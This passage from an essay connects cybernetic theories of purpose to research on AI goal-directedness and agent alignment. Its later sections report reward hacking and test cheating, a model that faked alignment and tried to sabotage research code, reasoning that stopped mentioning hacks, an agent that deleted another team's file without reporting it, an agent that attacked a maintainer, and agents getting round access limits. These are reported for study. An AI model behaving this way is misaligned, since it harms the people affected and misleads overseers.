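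The Russian language can't easily explain why Bernstein's oldest papers took thirty-two years to be translated when work on control theory took one. Secrecy doesn't easily explain it either, because control theory was much more relevant to missiles than experiments on hungry dogs were. Its military value may even have helped, by giving the American government a reason to want translations. Glushkov's school was also accessible to Western readers. From 1965 an American publisher translated its journal, *Kibernetika*, so American engineers could read about Kiev's planning methods soon after they were published.

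The mathematicians had an advantage because readers can use a theorem without knowing the context it came from. Kalman could apply Lyapunov's method to an American control system without knowing anything about tsarist Russia. A reader who wanted to use Anokhin's work had to learn his vocabulary and follow a quarrel with Pavlov's heirs. Someone searching for Soviet work on feedback could easily have missed his papers, because he called it "reverse afferentation." Anokhin also gave no equations that an engineer could test. Red'ko and colleagues tried to supply them thirty years after his death.

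The Western response to Bernstein supports this explanation. Most of the Westerners who took up his work were specialists in human movement, who could use it directly because they were also trying to explain how the body coordinates so many joints. Cyberneticians had less reason to read him, because by then few of them studied limbs.

### A field that had moved on

Timing made the difference in vocabulary worse. According to Peters, by 1964 cybernetics had gone out of fashion in Western universities but was flourishing in the Soviet Union. Krushanov describes the Western decline as a split into computer science, programming, robotics, artificial intelligence and management. He attributes it to the faster pace of Western life, which sounds more like a national stereotype than an explanation. John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s, later recalled that he chose the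 name partly to avoid association with cybernetics and with Wiener.

Soviet cybernetics, by contrast, took in a very wide range of subjects. By 1967 the Academy's council on cybernetics had sections for chemistry, transport and justice, and physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov could protect their work by calling it "psychological cybernetics". Peters reports that the leading mathematicians could not agree on a definition. Kolmogorov based the subject on information, while Aleksei Lyapunov based it on set theory. A foreigner who wanted to learn the Soviet view of goals would have had trouble knowing which part of this work to read.

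Programmers in the two countries had more contact with each other. In 1966 and 1967, a chess program from McCarthy's circle played four games by telegraph against one from a Moscow physics institute. The Soviet program, the predecessor of Kaissa, won the match. In 1975, 220 foreign scientists came to Tbilisi for the Fourth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, probably as good a chance as Western researchers had ever had to meet many Soviet colleagues.

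Those visitors came for AI, and most Western AI researchers then treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols and saw little use for physiology. Their hosts mostly saw the computer as a tool that served people's goals, so they had no pressing reason to bring up theories of how an organism forms its own goals. Bernstein, Tsetlin and Anokhin could have made the case for those theories, but Bernstein and Tsetlin had died in 1966, and Anokhin had died the year before the conference.

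## Can these theories tell us whether an AI system has a goal?

Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting the numbers in a network until it performs well. They don't design its inner workings in detail, so they have no wiring diagram that shows whether it has a goal. They can still investigate whether its behaviour appears to serve a goal, and whether it represents a goal internally and uses it.

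The 1943 definition of purpose by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow concerns only behaviour, while Anokhin's acceptor of action results is a proposed internal mechanism. Behavioural and internal evidence can disagree. A chess program might store an accurate description of checkmate but play so badly that nobody watching would guess it had one. A system might also behave exactly as its makers intend during a test while having a different goal, because passing the test serves that goal.

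### Would it adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a behavioural test that tightens the old cybernetic definition. Under this test, a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it acts.

In their example, a mouse is on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters then put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the two probabilities swap. Given enough trials to learn this, a mouse that is after cheese will start heading left, but one that merely tends to go right will not.

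The test excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, because the rock would not adjust to a wider pipe. It also excludes Taylor's torpedo on a rope. More awkwardly, it excludes the thermostat, because if someone rewires the furnace to cool the room, the thermostat keeps switching it on and the room gets colder. Ashby's homeostat would pass, since it tries new connections whenever its needles stray.

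Kenton and colleagues agree that a thermostat alone fails the test, but add that a thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently if it controlled a cooling machine. They make the same distinction for most systems trained by reward, since the training process adapts but the finished system generally does not. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, fall somewhere in between. Even after training is over, a model that reads a note saying two buttons have been swapped can often press the right one. Whether it passes then depends on whether the experimenter tells it about the change.

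### Putting a number on it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a measurement. They choose a candidate goal and work out how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, assuming that it is otherwise as random as possible. Then they find the level that predicts the real system best and compare that prediction with blind guessing. For a single choice among *n* actions, the score is

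G = max over β of E[ln p(a | s)] + ln n

p(a | s) = exp(β U(s, a)) / Σ exp(β U(s, b))

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the system takes, and *U* is how well an action serves the candidate goal. The sum runs over every available action *b*. The number β is competence, where zero means random choice and a large value means near-perfect choice. *E* is the average over what the system actually does.

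Suppose a system picks the goal-serving one of two actions 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.9, so

G = 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ 0.37

The score is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A system that chooses by coin toss scores 0, and one that always picks the action that serves the goal scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

A system that picks the goal-serving action only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this, arguing that such consistent failure is no accident either, and note that a minus sign would separate the two cases. Scores also grow with the number of decisions. Ten two-way choices allow a score of up to 6.9 nats, so a high score may only reflect a long task.

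MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero on their measure of goal-directedness for any goal that its actions cannot affect. The Holy Grail does not exist, so nothing a knight does can affect whether he finds it. A knight who spends his life searching for it therefore scores the same as one who acts at random. An observer could fix this by scoring the knight in the world as he believes it to be, but that requires knowing his beliefs.

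The measure also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the observer may propose any goal, including "doing exactly what it did", every perfectly predictable system gets the maximum score. The measure is therefore informative only when the observer starts with a short list of plausible goals.

### Trying and being able

A weak chess player who tries hard will score badly on any measure based on good moves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has:

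goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 centimetres high, and full use of the model's ability would produce one 18 centimetres high. If the model builds a 17-centimetre tower, its score is 2/3.

Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately to estimate how well the model would do if it used its full ability. They recorded the errors it made when its only job was to measure a block, then simulated a builder that made the same errors and chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest. The model's real towers should match the simulated ones if it measures as carefully when it is also building.

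They gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic four kinds of task with three to five simulated blocks. The models had to find the two tallest blocks using unreliable measurements, divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers despite random mishaps and irrelevant text, or do all three together.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also appeared to fall slightly short on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but did not. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, although no block was taller than 10 centimetres.

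Telling a model to "really go for it" raised its score somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered the score. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. But the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing that goal well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. Companies have since replaced all eight models, so the scores themselves are mainly of historical interest.

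In the more recent paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate simulated mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

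Then the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues guess that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. An observer could describe this as a second, weaker goal or as a distraction, and counting moves will not show which description is right.

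### Plans that a researcher can edit

Researchers have two main tools for looking inside a neural network. A probe is a small program trained to read some fact, such as the position of the goal, from the network's internal activity. It can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Researchers test for use with an edit, which changes the activity while the network is running to see whether behaviour changes accordingly.

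The most convincing edits come from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). The network in this study plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level impossible. It learned by trial and error, without a separate component for predicting the game. For each square, probes could read from the network whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, these directions traced routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved if the network had time to compute before moving.

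Bush and colleagues then used 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The network normally took the short one. They edited its activity to mark the squares on the short path "never" and the start of the long path with the direction to take. The network then took the long path and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer edited. Random edits of similar size worked about 30 per cent of the time. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases.

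This is strong evidence that the network has a plan and uses it. It is much weaker evidence of a stored goal, because the edits changed only the route, and the network still put every box on a target. To show that it stores the goal, someone would have to edit it so that it put boxes somewhere else just as skilfully. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), another study of a Sokoban network, describes identifying a model's goal directly as a hope for further research.

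In language models, the clearest case is rhyme. If the first line of a couplet is "She felt a sudden sense of fright", the model has to end the second with something like "night", and it helps to choose that word before starting the line. This is a small version of Bernstein's required future. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line instead of using the rhyme represented at the line break.

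*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that edits at that last word reliably changed the rhyme in every model tested, including small ones, though planning was weaker in those. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that when researchers boosted a word, larger models more often adjusted the surrounding words to suit it, but it describes its uncertainty about the mechanism as "rather high".

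The maze-walking model was much harder to edit, and editing one layer at a time had no effect on its moves. Arghal and colleagues could still read a rough map from it, including the approximate position of the goal. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on that map, so many of the model's failures looked more like mistaken beliefs than lack of a goal.

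Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found something similar with the same model. Pushing its internal activity towards a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as a random push. Changing the written reasoning worked far better. The researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched every time if it had given its first choice a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was above 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the choice less than 10 per cent of the time.

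So for this model, the written reasoning is a better place to look for what guides the next move than the internal activity that Okcu and colleagues edited. The failed edits do not show that the model does not use its internal information, since the researchers may have edited the wrong part of the model. Successful edits can mislead too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that an edit can push a network into a state it would never reach on its own and activate pathways it does not normally use.

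### Looking for an acceptor

If an AI system had something like Anokhin's acceptor, it would form a description of the result before acting, compare the actual result with that description afterwards, and change course if the two did not match. Researchers have found each of these parts, though seldom all in one system.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an unusually clear comparator in a small language model they had trained to combine given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model writes out attempts, marks each failed one "not 28", and stops when it reaches 40 × 14 / 20. The comparison depends on attention heads, parts of the network that fetch information from earlier in the text. Certain heads fetch information from the target whenever the model finds a correct answer.

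Switching off just three of these heads made the model reject correct answers and keep searching. After similar edits, a larger, general-purpose model usually noticed its mistake and corrected it, so its checking must depend on more parts.

The number puzzle contains all three parts of the scheme, but the user supplies the description of the result. The "result" is also only the model's own arithmetic, so nothing in the outside world can produce an unexpected result.

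In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) came closer to finding a description that the system forms for itself. When asked to think of a food and discuss it, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct repeatedly chose the same few foods, which suggests that it settles on a topic before its first word. The researchers sometimes wrote the opening of its answer, such as "Haggis is", and then asked the model whether somebody had done so. It reliably detected this in five of eight subject areas. When they replaced its stored record of the question with the record from a request to describe haggis, it nearly always failed to detect the inserted opening. Conversely, they could make it deny writing an answer that it had written freely.

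Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with a stored intention. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The replaced record also contains the question, so a model that believes the request was about haggis has good reason to disown an answer about pizza, whatever it had intended. But this doesn't explain how the model noticed the inserted "Haggis is", since haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. The model may remember what it was going to choose, or may only register that haggis is an unlikely choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that some models can use earlier intentions to recognise inserted text, but describes such abilities as "highly unreliable".

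Llama's next-word predictions also became less certain when an inserted opening clashed with its preferred topic. This faintly resembles Anokhin's dog stopping to look around. The experiment did not test whether the model then steered back toward its preferred topic.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) reports a comparison much like von Holst and Mittelstaedt's in small artificial agents that learned to send messages. Each agent received a sometimes corrupted echo of its own message. In all ten training runs, the agents detected one step later when the echo differed from the original message. Their responses to the mismatch varied, and in two runs they did almost nothing.

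| System | Description before acting | Comparison afterwards | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Yes, as routes | No direct test | Some examples of replanning in levels where walls appear and vanish |
| Number-puzzle model | Yes, supplied by the user | Yes | Yes, it tries another combination |
| Llama on a free topic | Probably | Yes, when asked to report | Less certainty; no test of a return to the topic |
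| Message-sending agents | Yes, the intended message | Yes | Varies between training runs |
| Maze-walking language model | Yes, a rough map and the next few moves | No test | Changes its mind before acting; no test afterwards |

The maze experiments of Okcu and colleagues could not have found a full acceptor, because at each step the model was given only the current maze and no record of its earlier moves. The model often changed its decision while reasoning, but the correctness of its answers about the maze changed in only 14 of 682 such cases. The other changes probably did not come from discovering a mistake about the maze.

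Other researchers have looked for what makes a model backtrack in its reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity that makes a model backtrack when researchers add it, but does not fully explain backtracking. According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), lowering a model's confidence slightly improves its chances of recovering from a wrong answer. Neither result shows that the model compared an outcome with a stored description.

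It also matters here that the acceptor does not distinguish wanted results from expected ones. The number-puzzle model compares its answer with a wanted result, whereas Llama's response to an unlikely word reflects a prediction error, which a language model can make without wanting anything. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) reports a possible counterpart to the critic that Red'ko and colleagues added. It describes a small set of units whose activity predicts whether a model will reach the right answer, and another set that tracks δ, the change in the model's prospects after each step of reasoning.

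Silencing 1 per cent of one layer's units, chosen because they predicted success, cut a model's score on a mathematics test from 75 to 20 per cent on average, while silencing random units had little effect. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A unit can predict success without giving the model a goal of succeeding. Silencing also damages the model's reasoning without redirecting it towards anything else.

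None of these experiments fully matches Anokhin's swapped-food experiment. A researcher could let a software agent issue a command, replace the result with a different but equally useful one, and see whether the agent reacts. The researcher could then edit the agent's stored expectation to match the replacement. If the reaction disappeared, the agent must have been using that expectation to check the result.

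### Is there anything to find?

Some researchers think that talk of an AI system's goals is mostly a convenience for the observer. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that behavioural measures run into difficulty when goals are vague or underspecified, when the system is uncertain, and when several agents interact. Pask made the general point about observers in 1969. It also applies to the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, since the observer supplies the list of candidate goals.

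A different objection applies to language models in particular. On the "simulator" view, which Asvin G. and Lindsey trace to the pseudonymous writer Janus and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, a language model can play any character in its training text but is not itself any of those characters. Later training makes it play a helpful assistant by default. The assistant may have goals, as Hamlet does, but looking for them in the network would be like looking for Hamlet's goals in the actor. Everitt and colleagues also allow that language models may not be best understood as agents. The simulator view fits well with how easily one inserted sentence changed the maze-walking model's choice.

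Editing experiments provide the best reply to the first objection. Changing the arrows inside a Sokoban network makes it take a different path, which the researchers could predict, whereas an observer's description has no effect on the network. The observers chose what to look for, and might have missed a better description of the same activity. But the experiment could still have failed after they chose, as editing did at the line break in two of the three largest rhyming models.

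The reply to the simulator view is less complete. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models with assistant training predict their next words with much more certainty when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's, and with the most certainty when playing the default assistant. Models without that training show little or no such difference. The assistant therefore has a special place among the roles a trained model can play, but having a favoured role is not the same as having a goal. The experiments also used models much less capable than the best of their time.

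A system can have goals even if they change. Anokhin's dog wants food at noon and water an hour later, and both are goals. The number-puzzle model has a goal in the same modest sense while the target is in its input. However, the dog's changing goals all serve a body that lasts, and the puzzle model has no obvious equivalent. If a language model has longer-lasting goals, they should show up as the same preference under many different prompts, perhaps for brevity or for picking up keys. Researchers would then have to find that preference inside the network, change it, and check whether that one change altered behaviour under all those prompts.

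## What do they suggest for keeping an AI system on the intended goal?

Developers already release AI systems that write software and use websites for hours at a time, and they need those systems to do what people meant, even though no one has yet found out where a network keeps its goal, or whether it has one. The cybernetic theories suggest checking the result as well as the signal, working out the goal in dialogue instead of stating it once, and reconsidering the goal itself after a failure. Recent evidence on AI systems gives some reason to take all three precautions seriously, and also shows how they can backfire.

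### A thermometer that reads 3 degrees too high

Take the heating loop again, with the dial at 20, a gain of 99 and an unheated room at 5 degrees. With an accurate thermometer the room settles at 19.85. Now suppose the thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. The furnace responds to the reading, *y* + 3, rather than to the temperature *y*, so

y = K(r − (y + 3)) + d

y = (K(r − 3) + d)/(1 + K) = (99 × 17 + 5)/100 = 16.88

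The thermometer now reads 19.88, so anyone watching the display would think that the heating had improved slightly.

A stronger furnace makes the display look even better and leaves the room almost as cold:

| Gain | Reading | True temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18.80 | 15.80 |
| 99 | 19.88 | 16.88 |
| 999 | 19.99 | 16.99 |

With a gain of *K*, the loop divides the effect of a change in the weather on room temperature by 1 + *K*, but it passes on *K*/(1 + *K*) of any error in the thermometer. At a gain of 99, that is 99 per cent of the error. Raising the gain therefore makes the room less sensitive to the weather without correcting errors in the thermometer.

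A householder who discovers this fault can turn the dial to 23, and the room goes back to 19.85. That works because the error stays at 3 degrees whatever the furnace does. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. This is harder to correct because the system can find actions that change the error. Suppose raising the reading by a degree takes 1 unit of fuel with the furnace and a tenth of a unit with a lamp under the thermometer. A thermostat will never use the lamp, but a system that searches for the way to reach a reading of 20 with the least fuel will use it and leave the room at 5 degrees. Turning up the dial will only make the system move the lamp closer.

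AI agents differ greatly in how often they cheat to complete an ordinary task. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, measures the share of runs in which an agent does this, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0 and 18.6 per cent for two Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A third Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. Free space, which is presumably what a simple check would measure, went up as requested.

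The range of scores suggests that companies can reduce reward hacking a good deal. But a low score might also mean that a model recognises the tests, and 25 scenarios cover few of the situations where an agent could hack its reward.

Some of the cheating may come from agents taking their instructions literally. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. An agent could reasonably read that instruction as making the test the reference value, though nobody would want a programmer to act that way.

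A thermostat with a bad thermometer works properly once somebody replaces the part, but training on a bad signal changes the network itself, so correcting the signal afterwards does not undo the change. Hubinger (2025) describes a model that learned to reward hack in coding exercises that Anthropic uses for training. The model then faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage the code for the research project studying it. Further training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but not when it worked as an agent.

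### Would several checks help?

Anokhin's acceptor of action results holds several features of the expected result, such as the look, smell and taste of bread. A lamp can make the thermometer read too high, but it would not fool a person who also felt the radiator.

Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard programming task, a model solves it honestly 10 times, tries to cheat 100 times, and fails the rest of the time. An automatic check passes all the honest solutions and misses one cheat in ten. Training then rewards 10 honest solutions and 10 cheats, so half of what it reinforces is cheating. If we add two more checks with the same miss rate, and all three make mistakes independently, only one cheat in 1,000 gets past them all, and about 1 per cent of the rewarded attempts are cheats.

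The two extra checks bring a large improvement, but it depends on all three checks being independent. If they all read the same log file, and the model can write to that file, they will miss the same cheats, and half the rewards will again go to cheating. Training also makes any shared weakness matter more over time, because it reinforces whatever behavior passes the checks. Anokhin's dog has more independent checks, since nothing it does to the bread's smell is likely to change the taste in the same direction.

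In the case of the deleted file, a second check on whether the other team's software still worked would have caught the problem, but somebody has to think of that check in advance. A checker could learn what a normal result looks like from many good ones, as a dog gets its list of features from all the meals it remembers. But it would then tend to raise the alarm over good solutions that were merely unusual, like the dog that hesitated over meat.

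Developers also have to keep at least one check out of the training loop, as an accident at Google shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people read it to see whether a model is about to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. According to figures from Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61 per cent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

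If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The reasoning had been an independent measurement of the model's behaviour, and the penalty made it part of the control loop. Google's run was small and fed into no released model. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

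Several checks therefore help if they fail for different reasons and training can't influence all of them. They don't help if they check for the wrong result. A dog trained to fetch the left slipper won't discover, even with perfect senses, that its owner needed the right one.

### The purpose put into the machine

In May 1960, a month before he went to Moscow, Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* about machines that faithfully pursue the wrong result. Wiener (1960) compared them to the magic in folk tales, which grants exactly what people ask for. In "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200. A factory official arrives to say that the man's son has died in the machinery and the company is offering £200 as a consolation.

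Wiener expected the same from machines. Learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles, and they would have to learn from war games because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country actually wanted, the machine could win under those rules even as the country was destroyed. Similarly, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody would buy.

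Much of the advice concerns timing. Wiener wrote that "human action is a feedback action", so people must be able to stop a machine and also learn in time that they should. He compared people without this feedback to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they get no signals about where their limbs are.

Speeding up a machine can make a tolerable delay in information ruinous. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and sells 6,000, and the owner learns of the surplus after 180 days. By then there are 720,000 unsold bottles. If the machine works ten times as fast and sales stay the same, the surplus grows by 94,000 bottles a day and reaches nearly 17 million, unless the owner finds out sooner.

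Wiener concluded that when people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This advice is sound, but people can seldom follow it. Glushkov's planners, for example, did not know whether they would rather go short of tractors or lorries until they had to choose. Wiener also noted that checkers programs beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, which makes it hard to foresee everything a purpose will lead to.

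Complaints from users suggest that incomplete instructions are a common problem today. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. Its automatic classifier put 43.4 per cent of them under overeagerness and only 6.0 per cent under reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and a user is far more likely to notice an agent that did too much than one that fooled a test. Still, these users seem to have had trouble mostly with agents going beyond the task, and people often forget to specify a task's limits.

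### Asking instead of assuming

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a way to build a machine that takes into account that its instructions may be incomplete. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and others now call it an assistance game. A person and a machine are rewarded for the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn the goal by watching what the person does and, in later versions, by asking.

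Suppose a ministry has steel for only some of the vehicles it wants. The machine assigns a 60 per cent probability to the planners caring more about tractors, and 40 per cent to their caring more about lorries. The right plan is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, so acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. If a question takes up planners' time worth 1 point and they answer correctly, asking is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points, so the machine asks. Above 90 per cent, acting at once is worth more than asking (9.5 points at 95 per cent, for example), so the machine would not ask.

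This machine needs no separate instruction to consult people, because it does so whenever its uncertainty is high enough. For the same reason, it stops consulting them when its uncertainty is low, even if it is wrong. It is also limited to the goals its designers included. If the planners really want buses but the designers included only tractors and lorries, no answer about tractors and lorries will reveal the mistake. Dmitry Pospelov's objection to the maze was the same, except that it concerned the choice of actions rather than goals.

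For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues moved beyond these in *AssistanceZero* (2025), with an assistant that helps a person construct a building in the video game Minecraft without being told what to build. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant did better than ones trained by imitation or by ordinary trial and error, and people who worked with it needed significantly fewer actions to finish. However, every possible goal was an arrangement of blocks, and the person already had one in mind.

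An assistance game treats conversation as a way to measure preferences a person already has. Glushkov's planners often did not have settled preferences at the start. In his dialogue, they find out what can be done and then change what they ask for. A supporter of assistance games could reply that the planners' real preferences never changed, and that when they dropped from 10,000 tractors to 9,000, they were only applying those preferences to new facts about steel. That reply covers many cases, perhaps most. It is weaker where the planners had no preference between tractors and lorries until the shortage made them form one, because before then the machine had nothing to measure.

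Companies now mostly try to get the same effect with written guidance and training. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced changes to the document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants them to go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. It calls this faithfulness the foundation of the approach. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the document explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants.

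OpenAI's arrangement of authority is the reverse of Glushkov's. In his method, the planners at the top said what they wanted and the managers below them changed the limits. OpenAI, at the top, sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users at the bottom say what they want. A user who runs into one of OpenAI's limits has nobody to bargain with. That is clearly right for a limit on help with weapons, but it is a loss when OpenAI has put a limit in the wrong place, because managers in Glushkov's system could have pointed out such a mistake.

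A document also controls nothing until a model is trained to follow it. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's admission that its present models do not yet fully meet the new version of its Model Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the new version is much like the old one, which he considers solid, but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. If he is right, this matters more than it would for a rule book, because easy examples fit many different ideas of what the person wants, much as a thermostat set to 20 degrees fits both the householder's purpose and the landlord's.

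### Who shapes the answers?

A machine that learns people's goals by talking to them can also change those goals. Suppose the ministry wants 10 thousand tractors and the factory can build only 8 thousand. Glushkov's method penalizes the shortfall of 2 thousand. That penalty falls to zero if the factory extends its assembly line, but also if the planners settle for 8 thousand. A machine that aims only to reduce the penalty has no reason to prefer the longer assembly line, and persuading the planners is probably cheaper. Persuasion would change the planners' stated wish without producing more tractors, just as a lamp under a thermometer changes the reading without warming the room.

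Glushkov had little reason to worry about this, because his computer only calculated penalties and did not argue. Current models argue fluently, and some also flatter or manipulate people. On Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns (design tricks that steer people towards choices they would not otherwise make). Sycophancy distorts the measurement differently from persuasion. A planner who suggests a bad idea and is told it is excellent will probably repeat it with more confidence, which gives the machine stronger evidence that the planner wants it.

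OpenAI's updated guidance includes supporting people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That is the right aim, but it is hard to test because good advice and manipulation can both change people's goals. Someone who asks for a faster car and ends up wanting a train ticket may have been manipulated or well informed, and the transcript could look much the same either way.

One safeguard is to write down what people want before the dialogue starts, and to give the machine no credit for any success that comes from a change in what they want. In the tractor case, settling for 8 thousand would still count as a miss of 2 thousand. The planners could accept the lower figure, but the machine would gain nothing by talking them into it. The drawback is that it would also gain nothing by talking them out of a foolish plan. Another safeguard is to have somebody else ask some of the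 questions. If the planners give one answer to the machine and a different one to a colleague, the machine's questions may be part of the cause.

### When a refusal counts as a disturbance

Anokhin's dog decides again when the result of its action differs from what it expected. This suggests that an AI agent whose action fails should reconsider whether it is pursuing the right goal, as well as how to reach it.

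When blocked, AI agents often reconsider how to reach a goal but not whether to pursue it. One agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used graphing library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure him into changing his mind, an incident that Anthropic (2026) calls a warning sign. The agent noticed that the result didn't match its goal, looked for a new action and tried it, as Anokhin described in his cycle. But it should have taken the refusal as a reason to give up the goal.

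Less dramatic cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Anthropic judges that the effects were minimal. Its earlier statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), covers more serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It names "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the problems.

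Explicit prohibitions don't reliably prevent this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating in a security test if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. All five leading models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When testers asked about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some cases, so the true cheating rates are probably higher than those measured.

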